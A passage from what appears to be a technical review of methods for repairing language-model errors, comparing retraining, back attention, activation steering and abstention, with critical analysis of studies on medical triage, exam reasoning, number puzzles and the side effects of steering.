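Retraining could remove the need for a detector and a selector. Li and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the correct tokens at the places where it had gone wrong. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points, compared with 6.8 for TCR. Training on whole correct solutions might have done better, because it would also have covered the steps between those tokens.

They also tested LOFIT, which fine-tunes the outputs of selected attention heads. After training on coin problems with 50 people, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55.8% of new ones, up from 48.3%. After training on problems with 10 people, it solved only 49.8%, so most of the benefit depended on training on long problems. With TCR, the model solved 60.4%.

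Retraining has done much better on number comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning by Yuchi and colleagues removed more than four fifths of their seven models' errors. They then added a second training objective, which rewarded the model when a probe could read the larger number from its activations:

total loss = answer loss + β · probe loss

With β = 0.02, this removed more than a third of the remaining errors, and two models reached at least 99% accuracy. Together, the two steps removed at least 87% of the original errors.

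By contrast, when Han and colleagues retrained three diagnosed layers in each model, they repaired only 5% to 11% of the flips on reworded maths problems. The tasks differ too much for this to show that training a few layers is a bad idea. Number comparisons all follow one rule, and thousands of examples are easy to generate, while reworded maths problems may need many different corrections.

### Back attention

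Back-patching copies an activation from a later layer to an earlier one, but someone has to find the right pair of layers for each question. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) trains an extra attention step to select what to copy.

In a question such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the activations at "mother" are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", because a transformer position can read only from earlier ones. In the upper layers, these activations favour "Maria". Yu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 568 such questions about people, comparing the right answer with two likely wrong ones. The model favoured the right answer (here, Leopold) in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate person (Maria) in 42.4%. When it favoured the intermediate person, the final position read the information about her at around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers could do little to look up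 her spouse, so "Maria" gained more support than "Leopold".

Back attention gives the model another chance to use this information:

1. Run the question normally and save the activations at every layer and position.
2. At a chosen low layer, compare each position's activation with the saved activations from that layer upwards, and use the matches to set attention weights.
3. Add the weighted blend to the low layer's input and run the model again.

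If L holds the low-layer activations and U the saved ones, the added term is

B = softmax((L W_Q)(U W_K)ᵀ / √d) (U W_V) W_O

where d sets the scale of the matches. In pretrained models, Yu and colleagues trained only the four W matrices and left all the original weights as they were. On the Mozart question, the trained step learned to copy activations from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the final position.

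They then compared models with back attention at layer 6 with the unmodified models:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.5% → 47.8% | 45.2% → 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% → 42.7% | 47.0% → 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.5% → 37.0% | 35.4% → 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8% → 40.1% | 44.3% → 66.8% |

The table overstates the second pass's contribution, because only the models with back attention were trained. They may have learned the answer format or shortcuts in the datasets. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters without the second pass would separate the effect of training from that of the second pass. There is some evidence that access to later layers matters. On sums of three numbers, back attention at layer 6 raised the original Llama-7B from 67.1% to 93.2%, but the gain shrank steadily as the researchers placed it at higher layers.

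An experiment with three tiny transformers is a fairer comparison, because all of them learned the same sums from scratch. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. Back attention runs the single layer twice, so its main advantage over the two-layer model is that it needs only 57% as many parameters.

The method doesn't require the hops to happen in a strict order, and Liu and colleagues dispute that they do for longer questions. The trained step can copy whatever is useful from the later layers. But the second pass adds computation for every token. When the software doesn't need an immediate answer, having the model write down "Maria" might work just as well.

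### When other components compensate

Disabling a faulty component may change nothing because others produce the same error. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, larger than those in most studies of this kind. The researchers measured the wrong sign's lead, its score before the softmax step minus the right sign's score.

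Deleting one layer's contribution to the sign had almost no effect in most models. In Llama-3.3-70B, deleting the contributions of five late layers together cut the wrong sign's log-probability lead over the right one by 4.25 on matrix problems and 7.09 on integrals, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Phi-4, deleting the contributions of the last 16 layers reduced the lead by only 1.28 on matrix problems. The median lead on those problems was 17.8, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as probable as the right one.

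The same late layers also write the correct signs. Removing enough of them to overturn an error could therefore damage right answers too.

A model can also respond more strongly as more components are deleted. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, and backup heads contributed more with successive removals. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by first removing the known heads, then searching for others whose removal does more harm than it did in the intact model.

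*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. Testing several strengths, from slight suppression to full removal, would help tell them apart. It might also reveal a strength that corrects the error with less damage than removing the component.

### Temporary or permanent

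A permanent change is better than steering or silencing when the failure is stable, there is enough data to train on, and nobody needs to switch the repair off. If a failure comes and goes between runs, training on it partly teaches the model to fit noise. Some temporary methods need training data too. Li and colleagues sampled about 20,000 problems from each of five tasks to train TCR's selector. A team with that much data could also try ordinary fine-tuning.

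A repair can apply to every input only if the faulty pattern is never useful. As decimals, 9.8 is larger than 9.11, but version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8. A model trained always to compare such numbers as decimals would put software versions in the wrong order. Silencing neurons only on decimal questions avoids this, as does fine-tuning on examples of both kinds, so that the model learns to use the context.

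When these conditions hold, retraining has the practical advantage that the repaired model runs on ordinary software, without a detector or extra computation for each answer. Back attention falls between the two. Adding it to a pretrained model requires training, but the original weights stay the same, so skipping the second pass restores the original model.

Later fine-tuning can also undo changes that were meant to be permanent. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits to a model's stored facts cause limited, local changes in its activations, which fine-tuning can overwrite because it affects many more layers. Anyone who relies on an edit should therefore retest it whenever they fine-tune the model for something else.

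## Failures that can be detected but not corrected by steering

A probe can sometimes separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, or dangerous cases from harmless ones, even when steering the same activations corrects few of the errors. Three studies from 2026 report this pattern, two on medical questions and one on number puzzles. The pattern may reflect a basic limit of steering, but several of the interventions had weaknesses that could explain the poor results on their own. The largest reported gap between detection and correction is also a difference between two different kinds of measure.

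### Hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied triage, the task of picking out patients who need prompt attention. They gave two models 400 patient messages and notes. Physicians had labelled 144 of these as hazards, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase like "call 911" or "call your doctor".

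Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe of its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so guessing gives 50%. Basu and colleagues call the 53-point difference between the probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

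Subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC doesn't measure such a gap, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the detection rate also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose two hazards score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign cases score 0.3 and 0.1. The AUROC is 100% because both hazards score higher than both benign cases, but a rule that flags scores above 0.5 would detect only one of the hazards. The subtraction gives a difference of 50 points, which lowering the threshold to 0.35 would eliminate.

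The probe and the model can be compared directly on accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the model 70%. Even this comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the physicians' labels for other cases in the set, while the model had only a short prompt describing what counts as a hazard.

The grading program also missed replies that used different wording to recommend action, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of its 79 apparent misses were probably grading errors.

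The data may have made the probe's task easier too. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, where the probe may have had access to little more than vocabulary because the researchers averaged the activations over all the words in a case. Also, 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician-written half, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages, so a classifier that could only distinguish the two sources would reach an AUROC of 83%. Qwen's activations probably contain information about danger, but 98.2% is a generous estimate of how much.

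### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues first tried concept steering on Steerling-8B, a model that processes inputs through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down individually. On the physician-written cases, the best setting was, oddly, to turn the hazard concepts off. This made the model detect 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Turning off random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones.

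Steerling originally detected 36% of these hazards. If it had flagged a random 36% of them on a second run, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections, so the random changes had roughly the same effect as guessing again. Steerling was already close to guessing, since it also flagged 24% of the benign cases. The high AUROC comes from a probe of Qwen, and there is no similar evidence that Steerling had the information needed to detect the hazards it missed.

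The other three methods acted on Qwen. One used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with hazards and held the top 20 at their average level for detected hazards. The paper calls the remaining two activation patching and steering with a "truthfulness separator vector", but both add the same kind of vector, the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones. They differ mainly in the layer where they add it.

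| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Strength | Misses repaired (of 79) | Detections damaged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard features | 1 or 2 times the average level | 0 | 0 |
| Average difference, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Average difference, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Average difference, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average difference, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

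At strength 1, steering did no better than a random direction. At strength 10, it corrected 24% of the misses but lost 6% of the original detections, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. A random direction at strength 5 did more harm than good, so the improvement probably depends on the direction. The improvement was still growing at the highest strength they tried, so a higher strength might have corrected more misses.

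However, the table covers only hazards. A vector that makes the model more likely to flag a hazard will correct misses without improving its judgement, and it will also cause false alarms among the benign cases, for which Basu and colleagues report no steered results. Qwen correctly cleared 216 benign cases before steering. If steering turned 15 of those into false alarms, overall accuracy would not change.

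The researchers also computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may overstate its effect. Because about half of the "missed" hazards were probably grading errors, some of the 19 repairs may only be changes in phrasing that let the grading program detect advice the model was already giving.

### Overthinking on medical exam questions

In the second medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, ten times each with written reasoning. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labeled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as overthinking. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label has little to do with length and mostly identifies errors on questions that the model usually gets right.

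A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing "other" would be 66.7% accurate, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe did better, distinguishing overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Both probes read the last token of a finished response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the first probe was barely better than guessing.

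Liu then tried 29 steering settings, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. They included average differences, probe directions, steering several layers at once, and vectors taken from the end of the question. No setting reliably raised accuracy, and a few lowered it. These are some of the results, along with three other kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
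|---|---|---|---|
| Vector matched to the type of failure | −0.2 | 32% | 17% |
| Direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 | 28% | 34% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 (not significant) | 36% | 16% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 3 | −3.8 | 34% | 22% |
| Deleting the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31% | 21% |
| Small trained network | +2.8 | 33% | 12% |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 | not reported here | not reported here |

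Every intervention with a reported repair rate fixed about a third of the wrong answers, even the interventions that lowered overall accuracy. One intervention lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, but a test on only the failures would have shown just its 28% repair rate. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

Majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, but required generating ten answers instead of one. It corrects overthinking almost by definition, because a failure is labelled overthinking only when most of the sampled answers are right. But the gain is measured over all the test questions, including those where voting could have confirmed a wrong answer. Ten changes to the prompt did no better than steering, and asking the model to criticise and refine its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9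 points.

### Entanglement and the specificity ratio

Liu suggests that steering fails here because of entanglement: the direction that signals failure also carries information the model uses to answer the question. On this account, a probe can detect the failure signal, but adding a vector along the direction changes everything that depends on it, and the new errors cancel the corrections.

To measure the overlap, Liu sorted failures into overthinking, factual errors and broken logic. For each type, the vector v is the average activation on right answers minus the average on that type of failure. The mean of the three vectors gives a shared direction. If u is a vector of length 1 along it, the specificity ratio is

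‖v − (v·u)u‖² / ‖v‖²

which is the fraction of v's squared length that lies outside the shared direction. If u is (1, 0) and v is (3, 1), for example, only the 1 lies outside, so the ratio is 1/10. The average for the three failure types was 0.119. For a vector that makes the model refuse requests, which did change Llama's behaviour, the ratio was 0.999.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the shared direction is an average of the three failure vectors, so they are bound to overlap with it, while the average excludes the refusal vector. When Liu included it, the ratio fell to 0.851 for refusal and rose to 0.335 for overthinking. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any random direction would have a ratio close to 1, but steering along random directions rarely does anything useful.

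The better evidence for entanglement is that deleting the overthinking direction lowers accuracy. In a test on 300 questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Deleting any of ten random directions lowered it by at most 2.0 points, and the average change was a gain of 0.3. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction. Liu acknowledges that the result would fit equally well if the direction were simply part of how the model reasons correctly, with no separate failure signal mixed in.

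A ratio of 0.119 means that the failure vectors point almost the same way as the shared direction, but steering with the failure vectors lowered performance by 0.2 points, while steering with the shared direction lowered it by 12.1. Entanglement does not explain this difference, which may come from how the method chose a vector for each question or from the layers it steered.

The results for the small trained network in the table offer some support for a milder version of the account, in which the failure signal and the useful information overlap only partly. A correction that depends on the input could then avoid some of the damage. The network learned a different correction for each activation instead of adding the same vector to all of them, and it repaired 140 answers and damaged 104.

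### A small model trained to solve number puzzles

Researchers can try only a small share of the possible places to steer in a large model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters, which made a much wider search practical. Their task, ChainSearch, is based on the Countdown numbers game, in which the player combines up to six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out each step, marks when it abandons an attempt and goes back, and finishes with an expression. It solves 71% of the puzzles.

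By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final expression would be right with an AUROC of about 94%. Most of the solution has been written by then, so this is little evidence that probes can predict the outcome early, but they were also clearly better than guessing near the start.

The researchers steered with probe directions, with average differences, and with vectors trained directly to make a correct final expression more likely. They tested 236 combinations of token position, component, strength and number of attention heads. Out of 256 puzzles, the best results in the comparison of steered attention heads repaired 5 and damaged 3 or 4. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions repaired 3 and damaged 7. Steering at more points in a solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

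The directly trained vectors are the most informative part, because they don't depend on a probe finding the right direction. But their training kept the steps the model had already written and rewarded a correct final expression. After a failed search, this teaches a vector to supply an answer the search never found, which does little to improve the search. The steering strengths were also chosen roughly, by comparing settings on 16 puzzles each, of which the model would normally fail about five.

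Some of the labels may also be wrong. For one set of directions, Nwadike and colleagues labelled each step by whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. Their example of a dead end, with the target 425 and the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, is actually solvable, because 3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10 is 25, and 450 − 25 is 425. If this error is in the labels and not just in the example, it would affect those directions, but not the ones based on whether the final answer was right.

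### Steering methods across 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The study provides evidence about how well steering transfers between models, but not about the gap between detection and correction, because it didn't try to correct errors found by a probe.

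Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and a task vector copies a whole activation from such a prompt. Researchers then insert the vector while the model answers a question without examples. The eleven test tasks included naming a country's capital and translating single words. The table shows how often the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples:

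| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These are shares of all model-task combinations, and they are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination after seeing the results.

The other method, DoLa, contrasts layers to favour factual answers. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the score of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, left Llama 3 8B at 32% and lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 44% to 39%. DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually over the layers, but in most of the models, right and wrong answers became more likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to separate them. The researchers found no clear pattern in the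 models' architecture that would explain the differences between them.

### Why a readable signal may not correct the answer

Basu and colleagues suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models. That conclusion depends on whether the model's output discards the information that the probe found. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, prove by counterexample that a probe's success on the model's errors can't establish that it does, because the right answer may score well in the output and narrowly lose to a wrong one. In their experiments on late training checkpoints, a decoder that read the final activations did no better on the model's errors than one that read its output scores for the candidate answers. The equivalent check for triage would be to rank the cases by how likely Qwen was to recommend urgent care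 and compare the ranking's AUROC with the probe's.

*Steering in the wrong place.* In the triage study, the probe read an average over all the tokens of a case, but steering changed only the last one. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, show why this mismatch could matter. They tested two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B on 60 triage cases, asking for either a free-text or a multiple-choice answer. Probes of the case description identified emergencies with an AUROC of 95% to 100% in both formats. At the token where the model picks a letter, the signal was weaker, the medical features they had identified were inactive, and most of the activity related to the multiple-choice instructions.

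A vector added at the last token may therefore act where there is little medical information. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated, because the cases and formats differ from those of Basu and colleagues. Steering at the tokens that describe the symptoms would test it directly.

Timing causes a similar problem in correcting overthinking. Most of the signal appears while the model is writing, and the probe reads it after the answer has been written. When Liu used a probe to decide at each token whether to steer, the probe classified 93% of the tokens as leading to a wrong answer, and none of the versions that steered selectively in this way reliably improved accuracy.

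The best direction for detecting something is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the two classes it separates differ only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which doesn't contain the signal.

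Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is a good reason not to steer with a probe's weights, but it can't explain the failures above, because all three studies also tried average differences.

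Steering may also fail because later layers can't use the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests for this by comparing how well the logit lens recovers the answer from an activation before and after a small network transforms it. A large gap means that the information is present in a form that doesn't line up with the output, so steering is unlikely to work. Liu adapted this test to overthinking and found a gap of 23 points.

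*Detecting hard questions.* The signal may also mark difficult inputs, and steering doesn't make them easier. This may explain some of the triage result, because the steering vector comes from comparing hazards the model caught with hazards it missed, and the missed ones were probably less obvious. This explanation fits overthinking less well, because a probe that was detecting difficulty should have worked at the end of the question, where it was almost useless.

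The sparse autoencoder in the triage study is the clearest case of weak implementation. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens from their 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, when only a few should be. By comparison, the sparse autoencoder that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features and allows 100 to be active at a time.

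Changing the hazard features altered none of the 144 verdicts, and neither did changing random features. Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the change. But applying a random vector at another layer of the same model changed 14 verdicts, so it seems more likely that the intervention was too weak or never took effect than that later layers compensated completely. Either way, the result provides almost no evidence about better autoencoders.

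A weak implementation is a less convincing explanation for the overthinking result. Liu used the same code to steer refusals, and the number of refused prompts rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. The effect was modest but in the intended direction, so a simple software fault is unlikely.

### How the successful cases differ

Steering has worked better when the answer comes soon after the intervention. A refusal begins within the first few words, and the type labels that Lucchetti and Guha repaired were only a few tokens long. Replies in the triage study could run to 300 tokens, and answers to the medical exam questions to 600, so a single adjustment applied at each token had to improve a whole chain of reasoning.

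Steering also works better when many failures need the same correction, such as less reliance on names in code, written working on COMPASS's maths problems, or a push towards one of two verdicts on syllogisms. Nwadike and colleagues note that other researchers have raised accuracy by steering habits such as how often a model reflects or changes its approach. General correctness is a different kind of target, because two exam questions about different diseases may not share a useful correction.

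Triage falls between these cases. The replies are long, but every missed hazard needs roughly the same change, which is to raise the alarm. This may be why triage was the only one of the three studies in which a fixed vector repaired clearly more than it damaged, at least among the hazards.

How well steering works may also depend on how far the model's training has progressed. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering guided by a probe could correct some errors about links stated in the prompt, such as which object belongs to which person. The overall benefit was almost zero early in training but grew as training went on.

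Other interventions may still close a gap that a fixed vector does not. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap in number comparisons, and retraining closed most of it. Basu and colleagues propose retraining as a next step for triage.

### Abstaining, resampling and passing a case to a person

An operator can use a detector without changing the model's processing, most simply by withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was right. It reached an AUROC of 61% on the test questions, compared with 57% for the best of five simple measures of the model's uncertainty. Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

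Withholding 40% of the answers to the 1,273 questions means withholding about 509, of which roughly 211 would be wrong and 298 right. A person who reviewed them would see half of the model's errors, only slightly more than the 40% they would see on average by reviewing the same number of answers at random. Withholding 30% instead gave about the same accuracy on the remaining answers, so reviewing the additional 10% brought little benefit.

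Asking the model the same question several times gives a stronger signal. On the training questions, agreement among ten answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 80%. The repeated answers also provide a possible replacement, which a probe cannot do. To save computation, an operator could ask nine more times only for the 40% of questions with the lowest probe scores. This would take an average of 4.6 answers per question instead of ten, but how much of the 7.4-point gain would remain is untested. A probe can also choose among several answers. With three answers per question, the one the probe scored highest was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote, a difference that could be due to chance.

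Knowing in advance which answers depend on the format would help with brittle performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that they could use probes of Gemma 3 4B in one format to predict which cases would change between right and wrong in another. An operator could run those cases in both formats and send any with conflicting answers to a person. The study used only 60 cases, so the finding needs a larger test. Moving the formatting instructions to the start of the prompt also changed the signal substantially.

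Passing cases to a person suits triage because a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as an independent monitor. It labels hazards directly, so it could alert a clinician regardless of what the model wrote. At 96% accuracy, it would make about 15 mistakes in 400 cases. But only 12 of the 200 real messages contained hazards, so a clinic would first need to test the probe on many more of its own messages.

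Steering can also make a model abstain. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "unknown" on factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. Steering made the models abstain on an additional 18% to 44% of the uncertain errors, but on only 2% to 5% of the confident ones. Resampling also misses confident errors, because a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating wins the majority vote.

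## Side effects of steering on other abilities and behaviour

A steering vector that repairs one task also acts on everything else the model does while steering is on. It may lower accuracy on unrelated questions, make answers longer, or change which requests the model refuses, and testing only the repaired task can't reveal these effects.

### Why a vector for one task changes others

Models represent features, which are properties such as the language of a text, as directions in their activations. They represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so many features must overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives this overlap as a reason why steering one concept shifts others.

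Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of the first changes the activation by (5, 0), which raises its projection onto the second by 5 × 0.6 = 3. Any computation that uses the second feature then receives a different input.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a measure. If h is the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature, then

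collateral damage = average of (f · (x − h))²

over all the other features. Leaving aside their rescaling of activations to length 1, the second feature in the example contributes 3² = 9. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But stronger steering would probably raise the measure and lower accuracy in any case, so the correlation doesn't show that overlap causes the harm.

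The change also spreads through the rest of the model. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector v added after layer k stays in the sum:

h_final = hₖ + αv + (updates from all later layers)

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this formula. Every later layer computes its update from the altered stream, so the vector can affect each layer differently. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the resulting shifts with one another at later layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One layer after the steering, the shifts were still almost uniform, with similarities of at least 0.8. They became less alike over the following layers, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and then grew more alike again towards the end of the model. If the vector is applied to every token, it also influences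 the text that the model generates, which then becomes part of the model's input.

A third cause of side effects is the size of the change steering makes to the activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering with a direct edit of the place where a model stored its current state. Steering produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, but it changed the activation 2.19 times as much as the matching direct edit. Some of that extra change may affect unrelated computations.

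### SteerScope: comparing side effects at equal efficacy

A method that barely changes the model will have few side effects, so comparing methods at one strength each can be misleading. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots side effects against efficacy over a range of strengths. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Two methods are prompts and two are forms of fine-tuning. The others steer activations with vectors that are computed as simple averages, learned through training, or generated by a network from a description.

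The researchers steered the model to make its answers express a given concept. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 72 pairs of responses to the same instructions, one with the concept and one without. GPT-4o-mini then scored how clearly the steered model's new answers expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

This score is the first of 15 metrics. Eleven others measure side effects:

- Three cover writing and instructions: fluency, relevance to the user's request, and compliance with precise instructions.
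- Three cover ability: exam questions from MMLU, language understanding, and the easiest problems in MATH.
- Five cover safety and reliability: truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters. Simple average differences kept much of their effect with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed more.

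Yang and colleagues combined the eleven side effects into a composite score by dividing each loss by its metric's range and averaging the results. A score of 0.12 therefore means an average loss of 12% of the range. They computed the score at up to 14 steering strengths per method, and it generally rose as the concept became more prominent.

Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written for that concept also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, a trained method that adjusts its strength at each token and acts on every layer, raised the 9-billion-parameter model's concept score by 1.30 points with a composite side effect of 0.12. That might still be acceptable to someone who needed more of the concept than the prompt produced.

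The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no alternative beat the prompt on both efficacy and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Steering may therefore be less harmful if an operator cares about only one or two abilities.

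These results for the larger model show how much the methods differ. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer (generated vectors) | 1.25 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
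| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

In English, steering with the average difference lost 0.83 points of relevance for each point of concept expression gained, compared with about 0.04 for the prompt. Prompts can also have large side effects. A cruder prompt, which told the model to include the concept even if the result made no sense, gained 1.45 points of concept expression and lost 0.51 points of relevance.

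The last two columns show results for unfamiliar prompts, here instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept still appeared about as often, but the answers were less relevant to the request. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare reduced relevance more in these languages, and 9 reduced fluency more. A test that checks only whether the intended effect persists on new inputs would miss these losses.

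Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searched for the best layers in four other models and found them between 35% and 70% of the way through. Layer 20 may therefore be too late in the smaller model, which would make some methods look weaker than they are.

### Whether the ranking applies to repairs

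Making a model express a concept can conflict with answering the user's question. If the concept is sailing and the user asks about tax returns, mentioning boats makes the answer less relevant, whichever method is used. An intervention that repairs errors doesn't have this conflict, because a correct answer is also relevant.

The goal in SteerScope also favours prompts, because a model can easily follow a request to mention sailing, while a request to answer correctly doesn't tell it what to do differently. When Lucchetti and Guha repaired type labels in code, steering usually worked better than a prompt with two solved examples. SteerScope's ranking of methods may therefore not hold for repairs, though the causes of side effects are the same.

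There is less evidence about repairs themselves. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered models towards individual tasks, including GSM8K, and tested them on 11 tasks. Performance barely fell on a broad set of everyday instructions, but it fell considerably more on some narrower tasks.

Steering for syllogisms also has uneven side effects. With the method in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, perplexity in various languages rose by more than 10% only at strengths of 0.8 or above, on a scale where 1 replaces the activation completely. On exam questions, however, accuracy fell more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in algebra and formal logic, as one would expect from a method that replaces concrete content with abstract symbols.

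Steering doesn't always have side effects, at least on the task it targets. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) raised accuracy on maths problems in several languages by an average of 4.86 points, and the unsteered model assigned the steered answers almost as high a probability as its own. But this comparison covered only answers to the maths problems, so it doesn't show whether steering affects other tasks.

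### How 67 behaviours affect each other

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects more systematically. They chose 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and adding security checks to code, and tested them on Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and on Qwen2.5-7B:

1. Build an average-difference vector for each behaviour, and keep the ones that reliably change their own behaviour (47 to 52 per model).
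2. Steer with each vector at five strengths, within the range where the text stays coherent, and generate four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts.
3. Have another model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, and average the slopes over the prompts.

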